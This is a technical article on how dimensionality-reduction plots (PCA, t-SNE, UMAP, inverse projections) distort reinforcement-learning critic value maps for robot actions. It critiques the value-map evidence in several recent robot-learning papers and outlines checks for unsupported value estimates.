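A projection takes a set of actions, such as the behaviour policy's actions and perturbed copies of them, and gives each one a position on the plane. The most common linear method is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the actions vary most. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections like PCA much more often than newer nonlinear methods.

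The software first computes the average action ā and the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all n actions. The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. An action a then goes to the position

z = ( v₁·(a − ā), v₂·(a − ā) ).

The *explained variance* of the picture is (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that no other plane retains more of the variance or allows a more accurate linear reconstruction of the original actions.

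PCA discards everything at right angles to v₁ and v₂, so for the seven-joint arm, each point on the plane represents a five-dimensional set of actions. Whether this matters depends on how the critic's values vary within that set, and PCA does not use those values.

### A plane that keeps 93% and misses the value

Suppose an action has three numbers that vary independently around zero, with normal distributions and variances of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The third might be the force with which the gripper closes, which demonstrators hardly vary even though it decides whether the mug slips. Let the critic be

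Q = 10a₃ − a₁² − a₂².

| Coordinate | Variance of the action | Share | Resulting variance of Q | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.09 | 64% | 0.0162 | 1.6% |
| a₂ | 0.04 | 29% | 0.0032 | 0.3% |
| a₃ | 0.01 | 7% | 1 | 98% |

PCA chooses a₁ and a₂ as the axes of the plot, and together they explain 93% of the variance in the actions (0.13 of 0.14). The discarded direction accounts for 98% of the variance in Q, so the plot can mislead most readers, who would take the 93% as a sign that it is faithful.

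The map's appearance depends on how the analyst colours it. If each dot is coloured by the value of its own action, the map is a speckle with no visible pattern, because actions in the same place differ in a₃. If the analyst averages about 100 actions per pixel, most of the speckle disappears, leaving a faint dome that is highest in the middle. A slice at a₃ = 0 would show the same dome without any speckle, falling from 0 in the middle to −0.52 at a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4. In both the averaged map and the slice, the average action looks best, but increasing a₃ by 0.1 raises the value by 1, about twice the drop from 0 to −0.52.

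One remedy is to choose the first axis by its effect on the value. The analyst can fit a linear function to Q over the sampled actions, use its gradient as the first axis, and apply PCA to the remaining variation in the actions to get the second. In this example, the first axis would be a₃. This plane emphasises differences in value, so it shouldn't be used to judge how sensitive the critic is to ordinary changes in an action.

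### Equal noise in every direction

PCA works best when the actions vary along only a few directions. A cloud of Gaussian perturbations varies equally in all directions, so every plane retains the same share of the variance. If each action has seven numbers, that share is 2/7, about 29%.

| Action | Numbers | Variance kept by the best plane | Typical distance shown for a true distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
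| Single action | 7 | 29% | 0.53 |
| Five-step chunk | 35 | 5.7% | 0.24 |
| Fifty-step chunk | 350 | 0.6% | 0.08 |

The last column matters most on a value map. Random noise mostly moves an action off the plane, so perturbed actions appear much closer to their starting action than they are. Adding noise of 0.1 to each number in a fifty-step chunk moves the chunk about 1.87 in the full action space but only about 0.14 on the picture. A reader would think the noisy chunk was close to a recorded one and might conclude that the data support its value.

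A small sample inflates the explained variance. For 64 random perturbations of a fifty-step chunk, PCA would give about 6%, ten times the correct figure, because it picks out directions in which those samples happen to spread. Another 64 samples would give different directions. To keep the axes the same for every set of perturbations, the analyst can fit PCA to the behaviour policy's actions, which usually have some structure, and then project the perturbed actions onto those axes. The projection still shrinks the distances between actions.

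### t-SNE and UMAP

Two popular nonlinear methods give up on preserving overall distances and try to keep neighbours together. *t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding* (t-SNE) first converts distances between actions into probabilities. For actions i and j,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖aᵢ − aₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all actions except i. The width σᵢ differs from action to action. The software adjusts it so that each action has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the *perplexity*. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by n gives a single closeness pᵢⱼ for each pair. On the plane, positions zᵢ and zⱼ have a closeness qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²). The software then moves the points to reduce

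Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ ),

which penalises the layout most for separating actions that were close.

*Uniform manifold approximation and projection* (UMAP) links each action to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then searches for a layout with similar links. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a comparison of the two methods, attributes their main difference to how UMAP places the points rather than how it models neighbour relations.

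In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of evidence that both methods are suited to finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not to comparing distances between points or clusters, how dense clusters are, or how well classes separate. In the 136 visual-analytics papers they examined, researchers often used the methods for such comparisons, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection method.

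Value maps mostly show distance from the data, so these limits affect them directly. Even what t-SNE shows about outliers is doubtful for this purpose. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the greatest distance among those other points. They prove that when there are many points, t-SNE can't draw an outlier with a ratio above about 3.3, however extreme it is in the data. In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2.

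t-SNE can hide outliers partly because its width σᵢ varies. An action far from all the others gets a large σᵢ, so it still has neighbours, and the layout has to put it near them. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. t-SNE could likewise mix unsupported actions in with recorded ones, and a reader would then mistake them for supported actions.

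Bergam and colleagues also show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE layouts unchanged. Independent noise has almost exactly this effect. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 350 numbers in every fifty-step chunk increases the squared distance between any two chunks by 2 × 350 × 0.1² = 7 on average. If an analyst perturbed all the recorded chunks this way and ran t-SNE again, the clusters could look much the same, although every chunk had moved by about 1.87. This can help a biologist who wants to ignore measurement noise, but it is a problem when the map is meant to show the perturbations.

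Clusters can also come from the sampling. The perturbation procedure makes 256 perturbed copies of each of 21 starting actions, and these will probably form 21 islands if the noise is small compared with the gaps between the starting actions. Those islands would reflect how the analyst chose the actions, regardless of what the critic had learned.

Plots of long chunks of pure random noise can also be unstable, because the distances between the chunks are all nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. By choosing the changes deliberately, they made t-SNE produce very different pictures. UMAP was just as unstable on these data.

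### What fills the space between the dots

A projection gives positions only to the sampled actions. To make a continuous coloured surface, plotting software interpolates between the values of nearby dots. The critic evaluates an action for every pixel of a slice, but most pixels on an interpolated surface don't correspond to any action. Their colours are guesses based on dots that may represent quite different actions.

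Jain and colleagues published such surfaces for a TD3 agent on Hopper, where each action consists of three torques. They sampled 10,000 actions evenly, placed them on a plane with UMAP, and joined neighbouring points with triangles to form a surface. Its height at each point was the critic's value for that action. In the ordinary task, the surface had one large high region that an actor could reach by climbing. In a restricted version, where only actions inside certain balls have any effect, the surface appeared to have several separate peaks.

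They warn that the triangles may add artificial roughness. Two dots can be neighbours on the plane and still differ in one torque, and the surface then has a spike or a pit between them even if Q changes smoothly. Their pendulum plots are better evidence that the restriction creates peaks, because those actions are single numbers and need no projection. For one pendulum, the curve was smooth in the ordinary task and had several peaks in the restricted one.

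For Hopper, slices would have avoided the problem with about the same number of evaluations. A stack of 21 slices of 21 × 21 pixels needs 9,261 evaluations and covers all three torques on a regular grid, without interpolation or distorted distances.

Jain and colleagues declined to draw conclusions for a walker with six torques and a four-legged robot with eight, because projecting their actions to a plane loses too much information. The sampling would also have been much sparser. Spread evenly, 10,000 actions give about 21 values per torque in three dimensions, but fewer than five in six and about three in eight. The same caution applies to a seven-joint arm, which has more action dimensions than the walker and fewer than the four-legged robot.

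### From a pixel back to an action

An *inverse projection* P⁻¹ assigns an action to every pixel p, so the software can colour the pixel by Q(s, P⁻¹(p)). *UnProjection* (2021) computes the inverse projection with a neural network, NNInv, which takes a position on the plane and produces a full vector. Researchers already use inverse projections to draw *decision maps*, which show how a classifier labels the points of a plane.

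With PCA, the simplest inverse maps each point (z₁, z₂) to the action ā + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂, which gives a flat slice through the average action ā. With t-SNE or UMAP, the result is usually a curved sheet. In both cases, the critic's value at each pixel is exact, but the surface covers a tiny part of the action space, and when it is curved, viewers can't easily tell which part.

In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) used image and phone-sensor data to compute the vectors corresponding to 100 × 100 pixels in the plane. They then counted how many directions were needed to describe each small neighbourhood of those vectors. About two were enough nearly everywhere, although the data had between 512 and 784 dimensions. Earlier inverse projections have the same limit.

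Their own method lets the user move the sheet. A network learns 16 numbers that describe what the projection lost about each data point, and the inverse projection uses these and the position on the plane. The user shifts part of the sheet towards a chosen data point with a slider. With one such target, the sheet swept through a space of about three dimensions. In an example with a three-dimensional dataset and six classes, the map of the same classifier changed as the sheet moved. For the robot arm, the target could be a demonstration with a firmer grip, and the colours might change a lot with the same critic.

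Analysts use an inverse projection mainly to fill the gaps between data points, but nobody can check its accuracy there. Wang and colleagues could measure the error only at real data points. On a line between a handwritten 9 and an 8, three older methods produced shapes that resembled no digit. A sheet fitted to robot actions could likewise pass through movements that no demonstrator or policy would make, such as carrying the mug into the lamp. An analyst can at least decode a few pixels from each gap and play the resulting movements in a simulator, without scoring them.

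### Checks on distortion

de Bodt and colleagues compare two-dimensional pictures to microscopes and telescopes. They can reveal something unexpected, but the resulting hypothesis then needs a separate test. On a value map, the analyst should first check whether a bright patch comes from the critic or from the drawing.

Explained variance is the easiest number to report for PCA. A low figure means that actions far apart may share a position. A high figure is less informative, as the example with 93% shows, so the map also needs a measure that involves the values:

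W = (average variance of Q within a pixel) / (variance of Q over all actions)

Position on the map nearly determines the value when W is near 0 and barely predicts it when W is near 1. In the three-number example, W is about 0.98. For equal noise in seven directions and a critic that increases linearly in a random direction, W averages 5/7, or 0.71. Measuring W requires several actions per pixel. The 5,376 perturbed actions from one state, spread over a 20 × 20 grid, average about 13 per pixel. Colouring a second map by the variance within each pixel shows where the first map is unreliable.

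To measure neighbourhood preservation, the analyst finds each action's ten nearest neighbours in the full action space and its ten nearest on the plane, then calculates the percentage that appear in both lists. With 5,376 actions, a random layout would score about 0.2%. The analyst should compute the score separately for each noise scale, since the average may be good even when the most heavily perturbed actions are badly placed. Some loss is unavoidable. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Snoeck and others that any method with a fixed small number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

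Redrawing the picture with other settings also takes little compute. Slices can be redrawn on other planes through the same action, and t-SNE and UMAP layouts with other random seeds and neighbourhood sizes. A peak that disappears when the seed changes is probably due to the layout, but one that remains isn't necessarily real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that layouts change from run to run on some datasets, while on others they are extremely stable even though they fit noise.

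Shuffling tests how much of a pattern could be due to chance. The analyst keeps every dot where it is, reassigns the values to the actions at random and redraws the map with the same smoothing. Interpolation produces hills even from shuffled values. If a colleague can't pick out the real map from 19 shuffled ones, its hills aren't evidence of a real pattern. Passing this test shows only that value depends on position in some way, which could be just a penalty that increases with distance from the data.

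Maps meant to be compared need the same colour scale. Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit the lowest and highest values in each picture, so a critic's estimates that range from 0.500 to 0.501 appear to vary as much as estimates that range from 0 to 1. A single false peak at 100 makes all the other actions look the same. For the mug task, a fixed scale from 0 to 1 covers every possible return, and separate colours for estimates below 0 and above 1 make impossible values easy to see.

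## What have published value maps shown?

Researchers have published value maps of robot actions as evidence that a critic is sound or that a policy has improved. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what conclusions such maps can support. The maps are hard to interpret partly because of distortion in the drawing, but also because, in several of them, training had already pushed the values towards the pattern that the researchers then found.

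### Demonstrated actions in high-value regions

Hume, a robot controller by Song and colleagues, generates several candidate action chunks, and a critic chooses which one to use. To check the critic, they mapped its values for LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which each action has seven numbers. They used PCA to place the candidates and the demonstrated actions on the same plane, and colored the maps by value. At steps 0, 1, 50 and 100 of a task, the demonstrated actions always lay in high-value regions. They conclude that this proves the critic's estimates are reasonable.

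Hume's critic is trained with Cal-QL's calibrated loss, which raises the values of demonstrated actions regardless of reward and lowers the values of a policy's actions. Demonstrated actions would therefore also fall in yellow (high-value) regions if the critic had learned only to recognise them.

Little of the contrast on these maps comes from the rewards. The last three transitions of each demonstration have a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The dataset normally contains only one action per state, and that action's target depends mostly on how soon the demonstration ended. The critic may learn that one demonstrator was faster than another in a similar situation, but it can't learn from successful demonstrations alone which other actions would have failed.

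Most candidates also contain leftover noise that the demonstrated actions don't, a difference that has nothing to do with the task. The noise remains because candidate n stops denoising at τ = 1 − (n − 1)ξ, where ξ is a fixed gap. A critic that gave clean movements higher values than noisy ones would produce much the same map.

The demonstrated actions were not at the very highest points of the map, and Song and colleagues take this as proof that the critic hasn't overfitted and gives appropriate values across the whole action space. A candidate with a higher value than the demonstration may be a better action or a false peak, and the map looks the same in both cases.

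They also conclude that the critic has captured the dynamics of the world, because the maps for steps 0 and 1 were similar while those for steps 50 and 100 were very different. Xu and colleagues report the same pattern in their maps for VGAS, at steps 0, 1, 50 and 120. But the camera image and the arm's position hardly change from one step to the next, so almost any smooth function of them, including an untrained network, would give similar maps for consecutive steps. Maps of distant steps can also differ because the candidates have changed, or because the software has fitted new PCA axes to them.

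A held-out test would be more informative. The engineer sets aside a tenth of the demonstrations and trains the critic on the rest, keeping each recording whole because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. In each held-out state, the robot's policy generates 20 fully denoised candidate actions, and the engineer records the percentage that the critic rates below the demonstrated action. A critic with no useful preference would average about 50%. An average of 90% would mean that the critic can recognise good demonstrations outside its training data, and noise couldn't explain the result. The test measures resemblance to a demonstrator, so it wouldn't show whether the candidates with low values would have failed.

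Another figure in the Hume paper shows action chunks without projecting them. In the Push-T task, the robot moves a dot around a flat surface to push a T-shaped block into place. Each action has two numbers, so Song and colleagues could draw ten candidate chunks of 30 actions each as paths on the surface, with stronger colours for higher values. Each path shows all 60 numbers in its chunk. A reader can judge whether the highest-valued path would push the block in the right direction, which is impossible with a point on a PCA map.

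### A gradient that the loss asks for

Xu and colleagues used maps to compare two critics trained on five demonstrations per task. The maps cover LIBERO-Object, where each action chunk has 32 steps of seven numbers, or 224 in all. They used PCA to project the policy's candidate chunks and the demonstrated chunk onto a plane, and rescaled the values to run from −1 to 1. A critic trained with CQL's conservative penalty gave the candidates uniformly low values. The VGAS critic, trained with their own loss, gave values that fell smoothly with distance from the demonstrated chunk. They conclude that CQL's critic can't distinguish near misses from failures, and that their loss restores this ability.

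However, a critic can rank the candidates correctly even if its map looks flat. For example, it might give 0.90 to the demonstrated chunk and between 0.10 and 0.18 to the candidates. If rescaling sets the lowest value to −1 and the highest to 1, the candidates run from −1 to −0.8 and have almost the same colour. The robot needs only a correct ranking, because it picks the candidate with the highest value, however small its lead.

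Xu and colleagues also tested the critics' rankings directly, on 45 unseen demonstrations per task. In each state they drew eight candidate chunks and checked whether the candidate the critic valued most was also the closest to the demonstrated chunk, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The VGAS critic did well on this test. CQL's critic could give the demonstrated chunk a high value when it was among the options, but it ranked the candidates less reliably when the demonstrated chunk was absent. This supports the interpretation of the flat map, at least if the critic should value closeness to the demonstration. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that closeness is an imperfect proxy for success.

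The smooth gradient on the VGAS map is largely what its loss asks for. Besides lowering the target for an altered chunk with its distance from the demonstration, the loss compares pairs of chunks. For chunks i and j at squared distances dᵢ and dⱼ, it pulls the difference in value

Q(s, i) − Q(s, j) towards β(dⱼ − dᵢ),

with β = 2 on LIBERO-Object. If the squared distances are 0.1 and 0.3, the closer chunk should be worth 0.4 more than the other. The target would be the same if the closer chunk missed the object and the other one grasped it.

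The map has a gap between the candidates and the demonstrated chunk. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the policy's tendency to produce smoothed, average movements, and they stress that the value keeps rising across it. The training data also explain this rise. They include weighted averages of a demonstrated chunk and a candidate, which lie on the straight line between the two and have targets that rise towards the demonstration. PCA maps straight lines to straight lines, so these averages fall across the gap on the map.

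An analyst could look for anything beyond the loss by colouring the map with

Q(s, ã) + β‖ã − a‖²,

where a is the demonstrated chunk and the distance uses the same weights as the loss. If the critic has learned only the distance formula, this sum is the same everywhere and the map becomes flat. Any remaining pattern comes from errors in the fit or from something else the critic has learned, and would be worth investigating.

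### What the success rates add

Both robots act on their critics' rankings, so their success rates are evidence that the maps can't supply. Xu and colleagues report these averages over LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| How the robot chose its chunk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, no critic | 39.8% |
| CQL critic with the VGAS network | 41.8% |
| VGAS critic | 49.0% |
| VGAS critic without the temporal-difference loss | 45.5% |
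| VGAS critic without the distance terms | 36.4% |

The VGAS critic added 9.2 percentage points to the policy's success rate, far more than CQL's critic did with the same network. The gradient on the map is therefore useful for choosing chunks. But when Xu and colleagues removed the temporal-difference loss, the critic still added 5.7 points. The distance targets still contained a value computed from rewards, but this value is the same for all chunks in a state, so it doesn't directly affect how the critic ranks them. When they removed the distance terms instead, the robot did worse than with no critic.

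Most of the gain thus seems to come from preferring chunks that resemble a demonstrator's. The test layouts differed from those in the training demonstrations, so the critic had to predict how a demonstrator would move in a new situation, which is useful when the policy has seen only five examples. But the gain is weak evidence that a chunk with a higher value would bring a higher return, especially if the chunk is good in a way that no demonstrator showed.

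Another of their experiments bears on false peaks. On LIBERO-Goal, the success rate was 52.0% with one candidate, 60.2% with four, 60.6% with eight and 61.2% with 16. If the critic greatly overestimated some of the policy's bad chunks, larger sets of candidates would include more of them and the success rate would eventually fall, but it was still rising slightly at 16. All the candidates came from the policy, so the critic could still have false peaks at chunks that the policy never generates.

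Hume succeeded in 98.6% of attempts on LIBERO when its critic chose among five candidates, and in 84.9% when the choice was random. This difference overstates the critic's contribution, because avoiding the noisiest candidates would also help. With only one candidate, which should always be fully denoised according to the paper's formula, Hume succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. Choosing with the critic was still 4.8 points better, which suggests that the critic does more than detect noise. On real robots, the corresponding gap was 37 points.

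These results are better evidence for Hume's critic than the yellow regions on its maps, but they only test how it ranks a few candidate actions. The robot would make the same choices if every estimate were twice the true return.

### Colouring a policy by its own critic

In *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a map to check whether a diffusion policy trained with their method, DPBAC, had improved on the behaviour in its offline dataset. They took 150 state–action pairs from the dataset and had the trained policy generate an action in each of the same states. They then used t-SNE to place all 300 pairs on a plane, with circles for the recorded pairs and squares for the policy's, and coloured each pair by the trained critic's value estimate. The squares covered much the same area as the circles and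 generally had higher values. Dong and colleagues conclude that the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour while moving towards better actions.

The policy's training makes the higher values almost inevitable. Its loss is

imitation loss − c · E[Q(s, a)],

where the policy chooses a and c is a positive weight. Minimising the second term makes the policy produce actions to which this critic gives high values. If the same critic then colours the map, the policy's actions will look better than the recorded ones unless the optimisation has failed or the imitation term is too strong.

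An example with a useless critic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the policy can choose among 20 actions in each state, all as good as the recorded one, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's estimates for all 21 actions differ only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy's action has a higher estimate than the recorded action in 20 out of 21 states, and the average lead is about 1.9. On a map of 150 states, about 143 of the squares would be brighter than their circles, although the policy is no better than the demonstrators.

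Brighter squares can therefore confirm that the policy has learned to choose actions its critic values highly, but not that those values are accurate. A critic can also be biased against the policy's actions, as in CQL, which lowers their values during training. The same policy might look good on a map coloured by DPBAC's critic and bad on one coloured by a CQL critic.

DPBAC's colours also reflect the behaviour policy's value, not just the learned policy's return. Its critic's target includes the term η(Q^μ − Q), where Q^μ is a separate estimate of the behaviour policy's value and η is 0.35. When training settles, each value is about 74% the ordinary target and 26% Q^μ. The added term should restrain overestimation.

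Dong and colleagues have better evidence elsewhere in the paper. On nine datasets for simulated robots, DPBAC averaged 87.4 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while plain imitation averaged 49.7, so the policy did improve on the recorded behaviour, as they inferred from the map. They also compared the critic's estimates at the start of an episode with Monte Carlo returns on two datasets for a simulated walker. The error was large without the correction, fell as η increased and rose again when η became too large. They attribute the rise to underestimation, but they measured the absolute error, which doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

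Their proof that the critic converges doesn't add much, because it requires γ + η to be less than 1. With η = 0.35, the discount factor γ would have to be below 0.65. Even at 0.65, a reward ten steps away would count for little more than 1% of its value.

### Colours from a separate critic

Colouring the map with a critic that was not used to train the policy solves this problem only if the two critics' errors are independent. In the example with 20 equally good actions, a second critic with independent errors would give the policy's action the higher value in about half of the states, correctly showing no improvement. If the two critics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second critic would still give the policy's action the higher value in about three quarters of the states.

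Critics with the same architecture and training data can easily share errors. In the Hopper experiments of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, even the lowest estimate from 20 ordinary critics was far too high. Starting a second critic from different random weights is therefore a weak safeguard against such errors.

*RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate diagnostic critic to colour its t-SNE maps of action chunks. The method improves diffusion and flow policies through practice, without following the slope of a Q-function. It estimates each chunk's advantage from the rewards that followed and a value network's predictions, then makes chunks with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

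The circularity is weaker here than in DPBAC for two reasons. Real rewards contribute to the advantage of every chunk the robot executes, so a chunk that looks good but keeps failing becomes less likely. The policy also has no direct way to exploit the diagnostic critic's particular errors, because that critic doesn't train it.

A separate critic can still be wrong in the same places as the value network if both learn from the same attempts. To make it more independent, the engineer could train it on attempts that the policy never learned from, and then compare its estimates with measured returns for some of the plotted chunks. If the estimates are accurate for both the original and the fine-tuned policy, a difference in colour between the two is good evidence of improvement.

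RoboFFT's success rates do not depend on the colours in any critic's value map. On four simulated manipulation tasks, they were similar to or higher than those of methods that train through the whole denoising process. The advantage was clearest on the harder tasks, especially when the policy worked from camera images.

### Overlap, clusters and smoothed heatmaps

Researchers have based several conclusions from t-SNE maps on the positions of the points rather than their colours. Dong and colleagues inferred from the overlap of circles and squares that DPBAC's policy stays close to the behaviour in the data. But each square has the same state as one of the circles, and the state makes up most of each point. For the simulated walker, 17 of the 23 numbers describe the state and the other six describe the action.

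If all 23 numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated state-action pairs are typically √(2 × 23) ≈ 6.8 apart, while two pairs with the same state but unrelated actions are typically only √(2 × 6) ≈ 3.5 apart. So t-SNE would tend to put a square close to its circle even if the policy ignored the recorded behaviour. Projecting only the actions, or the difference between the two actions in each state, would test the overlap more fairly.

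Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, projected the actions alone. Their method, SOM, trains a policy online to turn random noise into an action in a single step. They compared it with an earlier one-step policy called MFP. Starting from one initial state, they ran SOM for five steps and drew 100 actions from each policy at each of the five states. They then used t-SNE to plot each policy's 500 actions in two dimensions, over a smoothed heatmap of the critic's values. SOM's actions formed tight clusters around the high-value regions, while MFP's were more spread out. Kim, Ki and colleagues take this as support for their claim that SOM shifts its policy towards high values.

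Pooling five states makes this map hard to interpret. A policy that takes nearly the same action every time in a given state will produce up to five clusters, one for each state. The same action can also have five different values, one per state, but the heatmap shows only one colour at each position. The tightness of the clusters is also doubtful evidence, because t-SNE isn't suited to comparing densities.

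The smoothing may also make worse actions look better. The heatmap comes from a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on every point and adds the bumps together. If the height of each bump is the critic's value, a hundred neighbouring actions with a value of 1 add up to 100, while ten neighbouring actions with a value of 5 add up to only 50. The worse actions then get the brighter colour because there are more of them. Dividing by the local number of points would solve this, but the paper describes no such step, so the bright region around a tight cluster may come from the number of points rather than their values.

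The circularity problem may apply here too. SOM trains its policy to follow the slope of its critic, after smoothing that slope with random noise. If the map also shows this critic's values, we would expect SOM's actions to look better than MFP's, because MFP was trained with a different critic. The paper doesn't specify which critic was used for the map. High values for SOM's actions under MFP's critic would be more convincing.

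SOM's returns show that it was the better policy on all three robots in the maps. Its average return versus MFP's was 15,790 versus 6,400 on HalfCheetah, 3,425 versus 1,280 on Hopper, and 5,473 versus 1,850 on the walker.

The same paper has a simpler experiment in which the reward of every action is known. Each action is a pair of numbers, and the reward has eight peaks arranged in a circle, four high and four low. Kim, Ki and colleagues started each policy from a grid of 49 noise values and drew an arrow from each value to the resulting action. SOM's arrows reached all four high peaks, while MFP's converged on a single peak, so MFP's tighter cluster was a sign of failure here. The map needs no projection, and its colours show the known reward instead of a learned critic's estimates, so a reader can see directly which good actions each policy finds.

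Density can mislead in RoboFFT's maps as well. They contain up to 2,500 chunks per policy, and the software applies PCA with at most 30 components before t-SNE. In the task where a robot fits a square nut onto a peg, a chunk has 28 numbers, so PCA can keep all 28 dimensions. It then only rotates the data, which leaves every distance unchanged, so any distortion comes from t-SNE. A crowded area on the final map doesn't necessarily mean the policy uses those chunks more often. To measure that, an analyst can count how many chunks lie within a fixed distance of one another in the original 28 dimensions.

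### The five maps compared

Most of the independent evidence in these papers measures how well a whole policy performs. DPBAC's Monte Carlo check tests a critic's estimates, but only at the start of an episode, so the estimate at an individual bright point on a map could still be wrong.

| Study | Numbers per point | Sample | Projection | Critic that supplies the colours | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
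| Song and colleagues | 7 per action, 112 per chunk; paper doesn't specify which it plots | Not stated | PCA | Hume's own, with a loss that raises demonstrated actions | Success with and without the critic's choice |
| Xu and colleagues | 224 | Not stated | PCA | CQL's and VGAS's own; the VGAS loss lowers values with distance | Success with each critic and with parts of the loss removed |
| Dong and colleagues | State and action together, 23 for the walker | 150 recorded pairs and 150 from the policy | t-SNE | The critic that trained the policy | Benchmark scores; Monte Carlo returns on two datasets |
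| Kim, Ki and colleagues | 3 or 6 | 500 actions per policy, from five states | t-SNE with a smoothed heatmap | Not stated | Returns; a two-dimensional task with known rewards |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | 28 in the nut task | Up to 2,500 chunks per policy | PCA, then t-SNE | A separate diagnostic critic | Success rates |

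## How can an unsupported value be recognised without trying the action?

An analyst who can't run the robot can check a single bright point on a value map by computing several scores for the action from the critic, the dataset and models fitted to the data. One score compares the estimate with a bound on the possible returns, and an estimate outside that bound must be false. The other scores measure how well the data cover the action, or how much the predictions of several networks differ for it. A success rate averaged over hundreds of attempts is little help in judging a single point.

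### Returns that cannot occur

If every reward lies between R_min and R_max, the largest possible return collects R_max at every step for ever, which adds up to R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …). Every true value therefore lies between

R_min / (1 − γ) and R_max / (1 − γ).

An estimate outside these limits is wrong, however much data there is nearby. With a maximum reward of 1, the upper limit is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

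Knowledge of the task can tighten the limits considerably. The arm gets its reward for shelving the mug only once, so no return exceeds 1. If shelving the mug would take at least 30 more steps even at the arm's top speed, no return exceeds 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

The limits must be computed from the rewards the critic trained on. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) steers a robot hand away from unfamiliar situations using critics trained on the sum of two rescaled rewards, one for completing the task and one for reaching states that resemble the demonstrations. A limit computed from the task reward alone doesn't apply to these critics. Their high values also partly reflect how familiar the later states will be, so a value map would combine support with task success.

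Most false values lie within the limits, so this test misses them. For the mug, an estimate of 0.9 passes even if the grip really returns 0.1. In the example of the state that always returns to itself, bootstrapping inflated a true value of 100 to 198, which fails the test because it exceeds the limit of 100. If another state in the same task had a reward of 5, the limit would be 500 and the estimate of 198 would pass.

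### Distance to the nearest recorded action

Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, define an action a as out-of-distribution in state s if its distance to the nearest action recorded in s is at least δ. Since a continuous state hardly ever recurs, an analyst has to search similar states too:

d(s, a) = min √( Σⱼ ((aⱼ − aᵢⱼ) / wⱼ)² ), with the minimum over the recorded actions aᵢ in N(s).

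Here N(s) is a set of transitions with similar states, such as the 50 most similar, and wⱼ is the scale of coordinate j.

Scaling the coordinates can change which of two untried actions is farther from the recorded ones. Suppose each differs from its nearest recorded action in a single coordinate, the first by 0.05 metres in hand position and the second by 0.3 radians in wrist angle. Without scaling, the second is six times as far away. If the recorded positions vary by 0.01 metres and the angles by 0.2 radians, dividing by these amounts gives distances of 5 and 1.5, so the first is more than three times as far away.

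To judge whether a distance of 1.5 is large, the analyst can compute the same distance for recorded actions. Each calculation leaves out the whole recording that the action came from, because neighbouring steps would make the distance too small. An action whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of these distances is unusual for the dataset.

A short distance can still be misleading if s is unlike anything in the dataset, because even the 50 most similar states may be too different for their actions to be relevant. Gupta and colleagues separately measure how unfamiliar a state is. They fit a flow model that turns each recorded observation into a vector z resembling random noise, and use ‖z‖² as the score, which is large for unfamiliar observations.

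A single odd recording is also enough to make the distance zero, even if its outcome was luck. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) points out that recorded actions differ in how uncertain their values are, and that an agent that maximises the estimate tends to pick uncertain ones that look good by chance. Using the distance to the fifth-nearest recorded action guards against isolated recordings. But no version of the distance distinguishes an action in a gap between recorded actions from one beyond their outer edge, where the critic has to extrapolate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* criticises earlier methods for treating the two alike.

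Shimizu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised linear task, their critic's estimate for any action exceeds the true value by at most ε. The proof assumes that the estimates for all actions closer than δ are within ε of the truth. The distance score indicates accuracy only under this assumption, which a slightly wider grip that misses the mug's handle would violate.

### Reconstruction by a behaviour model

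Searching the whole dataset for every action is slow, so Shimizu and colleagues replace the search with a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses an action into a short code, given the state, and then rebuilds the action from the code. After training on the dataset, it should rebuild familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones badly. An action counts as out-of-distribution if

‖a − f(s, a)‖ ≥ δ,

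where f(s, a) is the rebuilt action and δ is the average error on the dataset. With this threshold, many recorded actions count as out-of-distribution too. If their errors are spread evenly around the average, about half of them do.

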